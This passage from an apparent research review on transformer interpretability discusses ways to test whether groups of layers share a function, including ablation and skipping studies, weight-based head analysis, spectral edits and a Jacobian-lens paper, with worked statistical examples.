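The peak depends strongly on design, so the 69% does not show that the profile is mostly independent of design. The depth term averages over the four designs, so it includes a peak of 15 that one of them hardly has. In the middle layers, $\alpha$ is −4, $\nu$ is −8 and $\kappa$ is −2. Norm placement therefore has twice the effect of the attention schedule, and changing both lowers the peak by more than the sum of the reductions from making each change alone to the starting design.

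The peak almost disappears when both the attention schedule and the norm change, which an experiment that changed one choice at a time would have missed. Changing only the attention schedule leaves a peak of 21, and changing only the norm leaves 13. Either result could suggest that the peak is learned and survives redesign. The rise from 50 in the early layers to 60 in the late ones is the same in all four designs. It could still come from the data, the training recipe or a design choice that all four models share.

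Three seeds give only a rough estimate of each effect. With global attention, switching to peri-norm lowers the peak by 12.5, 10 and 13.5 in the three pairs, an average of 12. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 14, but the correct multiplier for three pairs is 4.30, which widens the interval to between 7.5 and 16.5. This interval still excludes zero, but one equally wide around a difference of 3 or 4 would include it.

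Adding the shuffled training text suggested earlier would show whether the rise depends on the structure of language, but it would double the experiment to 24 runs. Most groups could train that many only with small models, and the results may not hold at larger sizes. In Billa's results, the difference between block types at around 150 million parameters had reversed by 1.4 billion. Researchers should therefore repeat at least one design at a larger size before applying the result to models like Qwen3 14B.

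## Testing whether a layer group shares a function

A factorial experiment can trace a pattern in the weights to its cause, but it can't show that the layers in a group do related work. To test that, researchers have to change the layers and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Removing one of the first layers usually does more damage than removing a middle one, so almost any division of a model into early, middle and late layers will partly predict the effect of removing a layer, even if the layers in each group don't share a function. A grouping reflects function only if it predicts the effects of interventions better than the layers' depth and configuration do.

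### Predicting the damage in held-out layers

Let $y$ be the rise in loss when an analyst removes a layer. A baseline regression predicts it from the layer's relative depth $z$, through a smooth curve $f$, and from its configuration $c$, such as its attention variant. A second regression adds one number $\gamma_g$ for each layer group $g$:

$$y = f(z) + \beta c + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = f(z) + \beta c + \gamma_g + \varepsilon .$$

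The analyst fits both to some models and predicts the damage in others. If $\hat y_0$ is the baseline's prediction and $\hat y_1$ the one that uses groups, the groups remove this share of the squared error:

$$1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y_1)^2}{\sum (y-\hat y_0)^2}.$$

In this invented example, the groups lower the prediction by 0.02 for two held-out layers and raise it by 0.02 for the other two:

| Layer | Actual rise in loss | Depth and configuration | With groups |
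|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0046 for the baseline and 0.0014 with groups, so the groups remove about 70% of the error. This percentage can be negative, since groups unrelated to function only add noise to predictions on new data.

Testing on new models requires a rule that assigns layers to groups in any model. The Qwen3 sections in the QK taxonomy have no such rule, since their number differs between model sizes. For these sections, the analyst would have to hold out layers of the same model, preferably several adjacent ones at a time, because a flexible curve can predict a single held-out layer fairly well by interpolating between its neighbours.

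Layers that cause equal damage don't necessarily share a function. Suppose that removing one layer costs 10 points on arithmetic and 2 on copying, while removing another costs 2 and 10. Both cost 6 points on average, but they seem to do different jobs. A better outcome to predict is the *damage profile*, the pattern across tasks that remains after subtracting each layer's average and each task's average:

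$$d_{\ell t} = y_{\ell t} - \bar y_{\ell} - \bar y_{t} + \bar y .$$

Layers with a shared function should have similar profiles even if some of them matter more than others.

### Skipping, swapping and reordering layers

The simplest intervention is to skip a layer, passing the residual stream unchanged to the next one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were skipped one at a time, only the first was crucial, and skipping any other barely raised perplexity.

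Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The middle layers account for this robustness, since skipping or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some.

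In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than skipping. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations can happen in either order. The residual stream offers a partial explanation that doesn't depend on what the layers do. Suppose that two neighbouring layers are roughly linear and add $Ax$ and $Bx$ to a stream $x$. The normal and swapped orders give

$$(I+B)(I+A)x \qquad\text{and}\qquad (I+A)(I+B)x,$$

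which differ by $(BA-AB)x$. If neither matrix stretches any vector by more than 0.1, skipping the second layer changes the stream by up to 11% of its original length, but swapping the two changes it by at most 2%. Any pair of layers that add little to the stream will therefore survive a swap. Since pre-norm makes later layers' contributions relatively small, robustness to swapping belongs in the baseline.

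Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of the text. Later layers turn those features into a prediction, and the final ones sharpen it by suppressing what is no longer relevant. The skipping results distinguish the two ends of a model from its middle but not the second stage from the third, so the evidence for that boundary comes from elsewhere.

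Some evidence that a layer group shares a function comes from the weights. Multiplying a feed-forward neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. If those effects have high kurtosis and a positive skew, the neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and Lad and colleagues count it as a prediction neuron. High kurtosis with a negative skew marks a suppression neuron. Across 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear about halfway through and peaked at about 85% of the depth, before suppression neurons overtook them. Intermediate predictions approached the final prediction fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. The statistic plausibly reflects function, but its link to behaviour is a correlation across depth.

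Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed whole runs of middle layers at once. They tested Llama 2 7B on five benchmarks and BERT-Large on a set of language tasks, and the ranking was similar in both:

| Change to the middle layers | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| skip them | whether the model needs them | gradual decline |
| run them in parallel and average the results | whether they need one another's output | less harmful than skipping |
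| run them in reverse | whether order matters | less harmful than running in parallel |
| run them in random order | whether order matters | less harmful than reversing |
| replace each with a copy of the centre layer | whether they are interchangeable | worst of all, soon close to guessing |

If the middle layers all did the same thing, copies of one could have replaced the rest. The copies failed, which is good evidence that the layers don't all do the same thing, even though their hidden states are similar and they tolerate one another's inputs. The failure doesn't show how different their functions are, because some of the damage comes from repetition. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that applying the same layer repeatedly pushes the hidden states away from what later layers normally receive. The SmolLM2 ablation map had a similar problem, because the ablation also put the wrong weights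 in a layer instead of removing it.

Layer order mattered most for mathematics and abstract reasoning. When the middle layers of Llama 2 7B ran in parallel, the model set up one word problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Unlike the other two models, Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward blocks within each layer in parallel, so a regression across model families should include block type in the configuration.

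These experiments suggest about three groups: a few layers at the start, one or two at the end, and a large middle. A weight-based grouping that only recovers those three provides no information beyond layer depth. To be useful, it would have to divide the middle layers in a way that predicts their damage profiles.

### Importance depends on the evaluation

The scoring method can change which layers look important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the MMLU benchmark in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops in score.

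The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 on HellaSwag and up to 0.8 on a test of looking up stored pairs, while removing a later layer had little effect. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, removing any one layer lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.06, but the losses extended into the middle of the model. On GSM8K, where models write out solutions to maths word problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused some of the largest drops, more than 0.5 in the worst cases.

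Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on middle and deep layers, but written answers also magnify small errors. If removing a layer makes 1% of tokens wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole solution wrong, a 200-token solution is correct with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The same damage might not change a multiple-choice score. Layer 35 is also the last layer of Qwen3-8B, so it may matter more for producing output than for reasoning. A control task with long answers but no reasoning, such as copying a passage, would help separate these explanations.

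One evaluation isn't enough to test a layer grouping. A group that predicts damage on multiple-choice questions may not predict it when the model has to write. The damage profiles should include both kinds of task, preferably with answers of similar length.

### Comparing a group with other groups of the same size

Removing any group of layers or neurons does some damage, so the damage needs to be compared with that from other groups. Earlier research on small networks took a comparative approach. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph whose edge strengths are the sizes of the weights. They divided the neurons into clusters with strong connections within them and weak connections between them, then compared the strength of the clustering with that in networks with shuffled weights.

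Hod and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters of neurons by lesioning them, or switching them off, and compared the results with lesions of random groups of the same size. They measured importance, which is how much performance falls, and coherence, which is whether the neurons in a cluster respond to related features. Even clusters based only on weights tended to contain important and coherent neurons. Random comparison groups are easy to construct for neurons but harder for layers, because layers drawn at random from across the model would differ from a contiguous group in depth as well as membership.

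A fairer comparison for a contiguous group is every other contiguous group of the same length. The low-kurtosis region in Llama 3.1 405B covers layers 33 to 48, which is 16 layers. The model has 126 layers, so it has $126 - 16 + 1 = 111$ windows of that length. A test of shared function could work like this:

1. Skip each layer in turn and record the damage on about 20 tasks.
2. Subtract the layer and task averages to get each layer's damage profile.
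3. For each window, average the correlations between the profiles of its 120 pairs of layers.
4. Rank the 111 windows by that average.

If the chosen window ranks first, the p-value is $1/111$, or about 0.009, the smallest possible value. Fifth place gives 0.045 and sixth gives 0.054, so the window has to rank in the top five to pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

This test can miss a real shared function because neighbouring windows overlap. The window from layer 32 to layer 47 shares 15 of its 16 layers with the chosen one. If layers 33 to 48 do share a function, several nearby windows will score almost as high, and a little noise could put five of them ahead. To avoid this, the analyst could decide beforehand to exclude the 30 other windows that overlap the chosen one. That leaves 80 for comparison, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/81$, or about 0.012.

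The p-value also depends on the assumption that, if kurtosis were unrelated to function, the chosen window would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the model. This is doubtful because middle layers have similar hidden states, so windows there may all have more similar damage profiles than windows at the ends. Leaving out the first and last ten layers would reduce the problem and still leave 91 windows. Subtracting a smooth curve from the windows' scores would reduce it further.

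Skipping one layer at a time can miss a group whose layers can substitute for one another. If any of the 16 layers can perform the function, removing one has little effect. The analyst should therefore also skip each window as a whole and see which tasks the model does worse on. A window would be a good candidate for a functional group if skipping its layers one at a time did little damage, but skipping them all together did unusually large damage on a narrow set of tasks.

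The same test would suit the cluster that Min and Wang found with their DOCS index in layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model has only 27 windows of six layers, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.037. A single group can barely pass the test here even if it ranks first, and stronger evidence would require applying the same rule to unrelated models.

### Inferring what heads do from their weights

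Some methods do predict function from weights, but they use more of the weights than a spectrum. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced MAPS, which tests whether a head implements a given relation between words, such as the one between a country and its capital. It multiplies the head's value and output weights, $W_{VO}$, by the embedding matrix $E$ on one side and the unembedding matrix $U$ on the other:

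$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U .$$

Each entry of $M$ estimates how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to another. To test for a relation, MAPS takes a list of word pairs and finds the fraction in which the second word is among the $k$ tokens the head promotes most for the first. If the top tokens for "France" and "Egypt" include "Paris" and "Cairo", respectively, but those for "Japan" don't include "Tokyo", the head scores 2/3. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if it scores 15% or more. For most relations they used $k = 10$ in models with about 50,000 tokens, so a head that promoted random tokens would match about one pair in 5,000.

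Researchers used the weights of six models to score attention heads on 20 relations, then checked the scores by running the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between the weight-based score and what the head promoted when the model ran was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.44 for linking a work to a location. For a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt, which suggests that some heads behave differently depending on context.

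They also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, and compared this with removing random heads. These are accuracies for some of the relations:

| Relation | All heads | Without its own heads | Without random heads | Other relations, before and after removing its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
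| word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

MAPS finds most of these heads in middle and upper layers, so random heads from the whole model aren't an ideal control for depth. The last column helps because it shows the effect on other abilities. Removing the heads for capitals destroyed the model's ability to name capitals but left the other abilities intact, and damage from depth alone would not be so selective. The heads for comparatives were less specialised.

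MAPS can do this because it keeps the directions in which a head reads and writes, information that a spectral class discards. An analyst could still use MAPS to study layer groups by giving each layer a profile of relation scores and checking whether layers in the same spectral class have unusually similar profiles. That would show which groups are worth testing by removing layers and running the model.

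Language models can now do a similar analysis. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, replicated a study in which GPT-6 Astra interpreted small networks from their weights. For one experiment, Kundu trained three character-level transformers with four layers of six heads each, one on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the weights of those layers, not the embeddings, and asked it to find the heads that copy from earlier text. The model could calculate anything from the weights but could not run the networks.

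To check the answers, Kundu ran the full models on sequences of random characters repeated twice and measured how strongly each head attended from a character in the second copy to the one after its match in the first. Each model had one head above the threshold for an induction head, and Claude named that head in all 15 runs. In every run, all the heads Claude named scored higher than any it left out.

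Depth explains part of this success. All three induction heads were in the last layer, so anyone who knew that induction heads need input from an earlier layer could narrow the search to about six heads. For the Python model, Claude named four of those six in every run, and a random choice of four would include the right one two times in three. The ranking is stronger evidence, because Claude's usual answers named four, one and three of the six heads in the three models, always the highest-scoring ones. With the layer already known, random guesses of those sizes would pick the highest-scoring heads in all three models once in $15 \times 6 \times 20 = 1{,}800$ attempts.

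Claude found the heads by multiplying query, key, value and output weights across layers and comparing the results with random matrices. Like MAPS, this method uses directions as well as singular values. Claude was much worse at identifying the models' training data, and answered "English" in all 15 runs. Kundu's test also measures only where the heads attend. Testing whether the model needs them for copying would require removing them.

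Another of Kundu's experiments shows that identifying a behaviour from the weights doesn't necessarily identify the layers responsible for it. Claude had to say which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M repeated users' suggestions back to them. Working from the weights alone, it was right in all six runs and pointed to heads in layers 16 and 17. When Kundu let it see attention patterns, it named heads in layers 11 and 12 instead, and only these passed a test on new prompts. The weights-only answers concerned what the heads copy, which an attention test can't settle, so both sets of layers may be involved.

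### Removing parts of the spectrum

Spectral groupings would be more convincing if the part of the spectrum that defines a group also mattered to what its layers do. To see which parts matter, Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M, divided them into ten equal bins, and set one bin to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity most for every matrix type. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle. Fine-tuning made the small values more important. Removing the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. A layer's spectrum therefore doesn't have a fixed functional meaning, even within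 one model.

The comparison between tenths matches the number of singular values but not their size, and it covers all layers at once. Staats and colleagues also found many more large singular values in the value matrix of layer 20 than in that of layer 2, which they took as a sign of stronger learning near the output. Dewage and colleagues found that the outliers' share of the total falls with depth, and concluded that early layers hold more structure. The observations don't conflict, because the models and measures differ, but the interpretations are opposed. Both interpretations could be tested by repeating the removals separately for early and late layers and removing the same amount of squared size from each.

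In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a layer group. They chose layers from the weights alone, before looking at behaviour. A layer qualified if its power-law exponent was below 2.5 and its largest singular values were unusually dominant for the model. In all four models, the rule selected one continuous range, such as layers 16 to 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

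They then removed the top 1% of directions from the selected layers' matrices, or two directions in a head with 128. As a control, they made changes with the same singular values in random directions, which matched the size of the real edit. The outlier experiments described earlier did not match size in this way. When they edited only the query and key weights, Llama's average over five reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.9 to 35.1, and to 54.8 with the random changes. The real edit did more harm in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant.

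The damage was uneven across tasks. The same kind of edit lowered the score on a test of tracking references through long texts from 73.6 to 61.8, but lowered the score on a common-sense test only from 76.8 to 74.9. This looks more like damage to a particular function than general damage to the model, and it fits the finding that attention became less focused on the relevant tokens.

These controls edit different directions in the same layers, so they show that the top directions matter but not that the rule picked special layers. The selected ranges all lie between about 40% and 80% of the way through their models, and a rule that ignored the weights and took the layers just past the middle would have chosen nearly the same ones. Running the edit on all the other windows of the same length would test the selection, but Llama 3.1 8B has only 24 nine-layer windows, so even if the selected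 one ranked first, the p-value would be 0.042.

Nor do the selected layers behave like a uniform group. Shihab and colleagues edited Llama's layers one at a time and measured the drop on GSM8K in points:

| Even-numbered layer | Drop | Odd-numbered layer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 14.7 | 19 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 21.2 | 21 | 7.6 |
| 22 | 18.9 | 23 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 11.4 | – | – |

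Editing any even-numbered layer lowered the score more than editing any odd-numbered one, with average drops of 14.9 and 6.3 points. The configuration doesn't explain this, since all layers of Llama 3.1 8B have the same design. The alternation is easy to see only once the results are known, so it needs checking in another model before anyone interprets it. Editing all nine layers together lowered the score by 34.3 points, far less than the 99.5-point sum of the separate drops. Overlapping roles could explain some of the difference, but the unedited model scored only 57.8, so the joint drop could not have reached 99.5.

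Pruning provides weaker evidence of the same kind. *AlphaPruning* (2024), the method that Hu and colleagues tried to improve, sets each layer's deletion rate from its power-law exponent. If this produces a better pruned model than a uniform rate does, the exponents give some information about how much deletion each layer can tolerate, but two layers that tolerate the same amount can do entirely different things.

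Even as a measure of tolerance to pruning, the exponent has to predict better than depth does. One control would set each layer's pruning rate by its position, with low rates near the first and last layers and high rates in the middle. Another would shuffle AlphaPruning's rates among the layers. If the original assignment outperformed both, the exponents would contain information about individual layers that depth doesn't provide.

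### A layer range defined by behaviour

Weight-based groups could also be compared with a range of layers found by another method, such as the one in Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the paper, Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report, hold in mind and reason with, and these representations play this role in only some layers.

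The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer's stream, over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

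Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the final normalisation and unembedding gives a ranked list of words. In roughly the first third of the model, these lists are mostly uninterpretable. In the middle layers they contain concepts the model is working with, and in the final few layers they switch to the next token. Interventions support the view that these differences reflect function. When these representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

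Where the range starts is less certain than what the range does. Early layers are further from the output, so a single averaged matrix has more computation to approximate, and the noisy lists there could partly reflect the limits of the method. Suppressing the same kind of representation at each depth and measuring the effect on reasoning would give a firmer boundary.

A group could also easily fall within a range this wide by chance. Suppose the range ran from layer 42 to layer 120 in a 126-layer model. Of the 111 windows of 16 consecutive layers, 64 would lie entirely inside it, so finding a group there would mean very little. It would be more informative if the group's boundaries matched the range's. The low-kurtosis region in Llama 3.1 405B would have nine layers before this range and seven inside it, which is a poor match for a group that supposedly shares one function. But the range's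 proportions come from a different family of models, and Llama's range might start earlier.

Researchers can apply the Jacobian lens to open models, so they could measure the range in Llama and the Qwen3 models. They could then check whether Darveshi's peaks and regions begin or end near the range's boundaries more often than randomly placed peaks and regions would. Anthropic's paper also reports that the directions the lens identifies line up more broadly with the weights of earlier and later layers than other directions do. A measure of this alignment would use singular vectors as well as singular values, and might find the boundaries where singular values alone do not.
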